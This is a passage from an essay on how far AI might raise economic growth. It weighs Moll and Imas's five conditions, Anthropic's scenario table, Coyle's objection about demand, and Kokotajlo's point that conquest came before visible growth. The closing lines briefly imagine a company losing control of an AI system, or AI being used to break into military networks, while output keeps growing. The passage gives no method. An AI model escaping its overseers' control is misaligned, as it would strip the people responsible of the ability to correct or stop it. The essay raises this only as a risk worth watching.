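Clancy's scaling assumes that ordinary yearly fluctuations in growth are a good guide to how large a lasting change can be. This is doubtful, because harvests caused many of the fluctuations in farming economies and have little to do with what a new technology can achieve. Errors in the medieval estimates probably also exaggerate the fluctuations, which makes the industrial acceleration look smaller by comparison and lowers the figure for today.

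The result also depends on using yearly growth instead of growth over longer periods. If the standard deviation of yearly growth was 4 percentage points before industrialisation and is 2 points now, the rise from 0.07% to 1.02% was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation now would take growth from 2% to 2.5%. But much of the old variation cancelled out over longer periods, because a normal harvest usually followed a bad one, while some modern recessions lower output permanently.

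If fluctuations cancelled out completely in the old economy but never did in the modern one, the standard deviation of average growth over fifty years would be 0.08 percentage points then and 0.28 now. The industrial rise would equal about 12 standard deviations, and a rise of as many standard deviations today would take growth from 2% to about 5.4%. These figures are invented and the second case is extreme, but they show that the historical comparison does not limit growth to 2.8%.

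Clancy argues more convincingly that we can learn little about 20% growth from the disbelief of an eighteenth-century observer, since nobody in 1750 had to imagine an economy growing that fast. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, finds that even in the strongest years of the Industrial Revolution, British output grew by only 2.3% a year, compared with an American average of 2.2% between 2000 and 2025. Industrialisation stands out because growth had been so slow before it and then continued for so long.

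### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Economists differ greatly in how much they expect AI to raise growth. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) contrasts Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year with the view of Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who conducted the settler mortality study, that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years.

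Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take a position between these. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They don't doubt the technology, and say that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. Nor do they think growth theory rules out an explosion in output, since a standard textbook model produces one if machines replace enough labour. But they argue that it would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

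1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care, and that people always want the two in equal amounts. AI then makes all the goods without workers, so the workers who made them move into care. Output of both can double but can't rise any further, because care still needs people. If the change takes 15 years, it adds about 4.7 percentage points a year to growth during that period and nothing afterwards. Automating half the economy therefore produces a large boom but not explosive growth. For growth to continue at that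 pace, AI would have to start providing care as well, or people would have to want less care relative to goods.

Davidson and colleagues challenge the first condition, since growth in their simulation becomes explosive with only 5% automation outside software research. On the second, they argue that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. The dispute is partly about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, and growth theory can't settle that question. The fourth condition seems too strict, because an economy can lose a good deal to cyberattacks and still grow quickly if its gains are larger.

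Moll and Imas recommend thinking about future income before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This helps catch careless forecasts, but the fact that a hundredfold increase sounds absurd is not evidence against it. World output did grow 59-fold after 1800, although it took 200 years, and that would have sounded absurd to someone living then too.

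They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet doesn't test their forecast closely, because they would still win if growth reached 12%, though they consider even 10% extremely unlikely.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, presents three scenarios for the American economy. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, while displaced workers search for new jobs. Korinek also co-wrote the study with the six-year explosion, and Jones devised the equation in which ideas become harder to find.

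The growth rates in the next table come from the scenarios, as cited by Coyle (2026) in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*. The levels of output come from Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*. The speed-up factor compares each growth rate with the rate without AI, about 2.0% a year.

| Scenario | Growth per year by 2030 | US output, January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Speed-up factor |
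|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 2.0% | $33.56 trillion | | |
| Modest | 2.4% | $34.10 trillion | 1.6% higher | 1.2 |
| Substantial | 5.4% | $36.34 trillion | 8.3% higher | 2.6 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | $44.44 trillion | 32% higher | 7.2 |

Growth in the extreme scenario speeds up during the period, so it averages only about 9.4% a year from January 2026. Its final growth rate is just under eight times the rate without AI, which falls short of Cotra's tenfold standard. The scenarios are not forecasts, and most of the difference between them comes from how much cognitive work AI does. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

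Even the modest scenario adds $540 billion to a year's output. That is about as much as the whole world produced in 1500, by Maddison's estimates, after adjusting for the rough doubling of American prices since 1990. Any measure based on absolute gains will therefore rank AI above farming, even if AI barely speeds up growth.

Higher output would not necessarily raise wages either. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour would earn about $20 trillion of the $44.44 trillion, roughly what it would earn without AI if its share stayed at 60%. All of the extra income would therefore go to the owners of capital. This makes Moll and Imas's question of who would buy the output a serious one, although the owners could buy it themselves or invest in more machines.

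Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults. Views varied widely, but the median answers matched the substantial scenario. These answers show what people expect, but they are hardly independent evidence of what will happen.

### Coyle's objection

Coyle objects that economists studying AI nearly always ask how much more it will allow people to produce, and rarely ask what people will want the extra production for. In her view, growth comes from meeting needs that people have not yet satisfied. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, it stops driving growth, and people spend their money on something else.

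Coyle's main examples are printing and electricity. Europe's scribes may have produced about 50,000 manuscripts a year before Gutenberg, and within fifty years of his first press, printers were making millions of books a year. A scribe could reasonably have expected printing to become the main source of growth. Printing now makes up 0.5% of British output and electricity generation about 2%, although the modern economy could not exist without either. Coyle expects AI's share of output to shrink too, as its services become cheap and people spend relatively more on human relationships and trust.

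An innovation can contribute a great deal while accounting for a small share of output. If Britain lost its electricity, it would lose far more than 2% of its output. Coyle agrees that electricity is fundamental, so her argument is compatible with AI making an enormous counterfactual contribution. It counts more strongly against the idea that AI must raise growth permanently, since each cheap solution shifts spending towards whatever remains scarce.

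The objection would be weaker if AI kept finding solutions to new problems. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Output per hour stayed higher afterwards, but its growth rate did not. They say that general-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, and inventions that made research more productive, such as the microscope, had longer-lasting effects on growth.

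AI that mainly writes emails and answers calls would resemble the light bulb, while AI that does research would resemble the microscope. Coyle accepts that AI has immense potential for discovery, but says its effect on growth will depend on how much people value its discoveries. By this standard, an AI's new proof in pure mathematics might show extraordinary ability but add nothing to output for decades.

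### What the figures show so far

AI has not yet visibly raised world growth. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, below the average of 3.7% since 1950. But wars, ageing populations and trade disputes also affect growth, so AI may still have had an effect.

National accounts also make AI's effect harder to see. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that they can both overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider benefits. Statisticians count spending on data centres as investment, so it raises output straight away, even if the AI never makes anyone more productive. But companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense, so part of what they create doesn't appear as investment.

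Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a domestically built data centre and $2 billion on training a model that remains useful for ten years. The $10 billion counts towards GDP as investment immediately. If the company treats the $2 billion as an expense, the model never appears as an asset, and any improvement it brings to hospitals or law firms is recorded later as their own productivity. A productivity J-curve could delay the appearance of that improvement in the figures further. Growth figures from the middle of an investment boom are therefore weak evidence for or against an AI revolution.

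### Conquest before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that even accurate GDP figures would come too late. He is more concerned with when AI's effects become irreversible than with how rich AI makes people. He points out that European powers had conquered much of the world before world growth visibly rose.

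World output grew by only about 0.32% a year between 1500 and 1820, a period in which Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires and the British East India Company took control of Bengal. The growth figures were also too noisy to serve as a warning. De Long's series implies growth of 0.27% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.12% in the first half of the seventeenth and 0.40% in the second half. Even with these figures, an economist in 1700 could not have told whether a lasting acceleration had begun.

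Output measures how much is produced, so it also leaves out changes in who holds power. A conqueror who seizes a silver mine changes who owns the silver without increasing the total. The conquest of the Americas was one of the most important events of the past thousand years, but disease and violence killed so many people that it probably reduced world output for a time, and it would therefore look like a small loss by the growth measure.

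Critics reply that output in the leading countries is a better gauge than world output, because new technology raises growth there first. Kokotajlo accepts this, but thinks most of his argument still holds. Even someone tracking British output would have had little warning of conquest. Output per person in Britain was growing by only 0.07% a year when Spain took Mexico and Peru, and the British gained Bengal before steam had any measurable effect on growth.

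The history is an imperfect guide to AI because European conquest did not depend only on technology. Smallpox killed much of the population of the Americas, and the Spanish had many local allies. AI would also affect larger economies than that of Britain in 1700, which produced about 3% of world output. If a country with 15% of world output raised its growth from 2.0% to 5.4%, world growth would rise by about 0.5 percentage points even if no other country sped up.

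That rise could still come after the most important events. A government could use AI to break into a rival's military networks, or a company could lose control of an AI system, while output kept growing by 3% a year.
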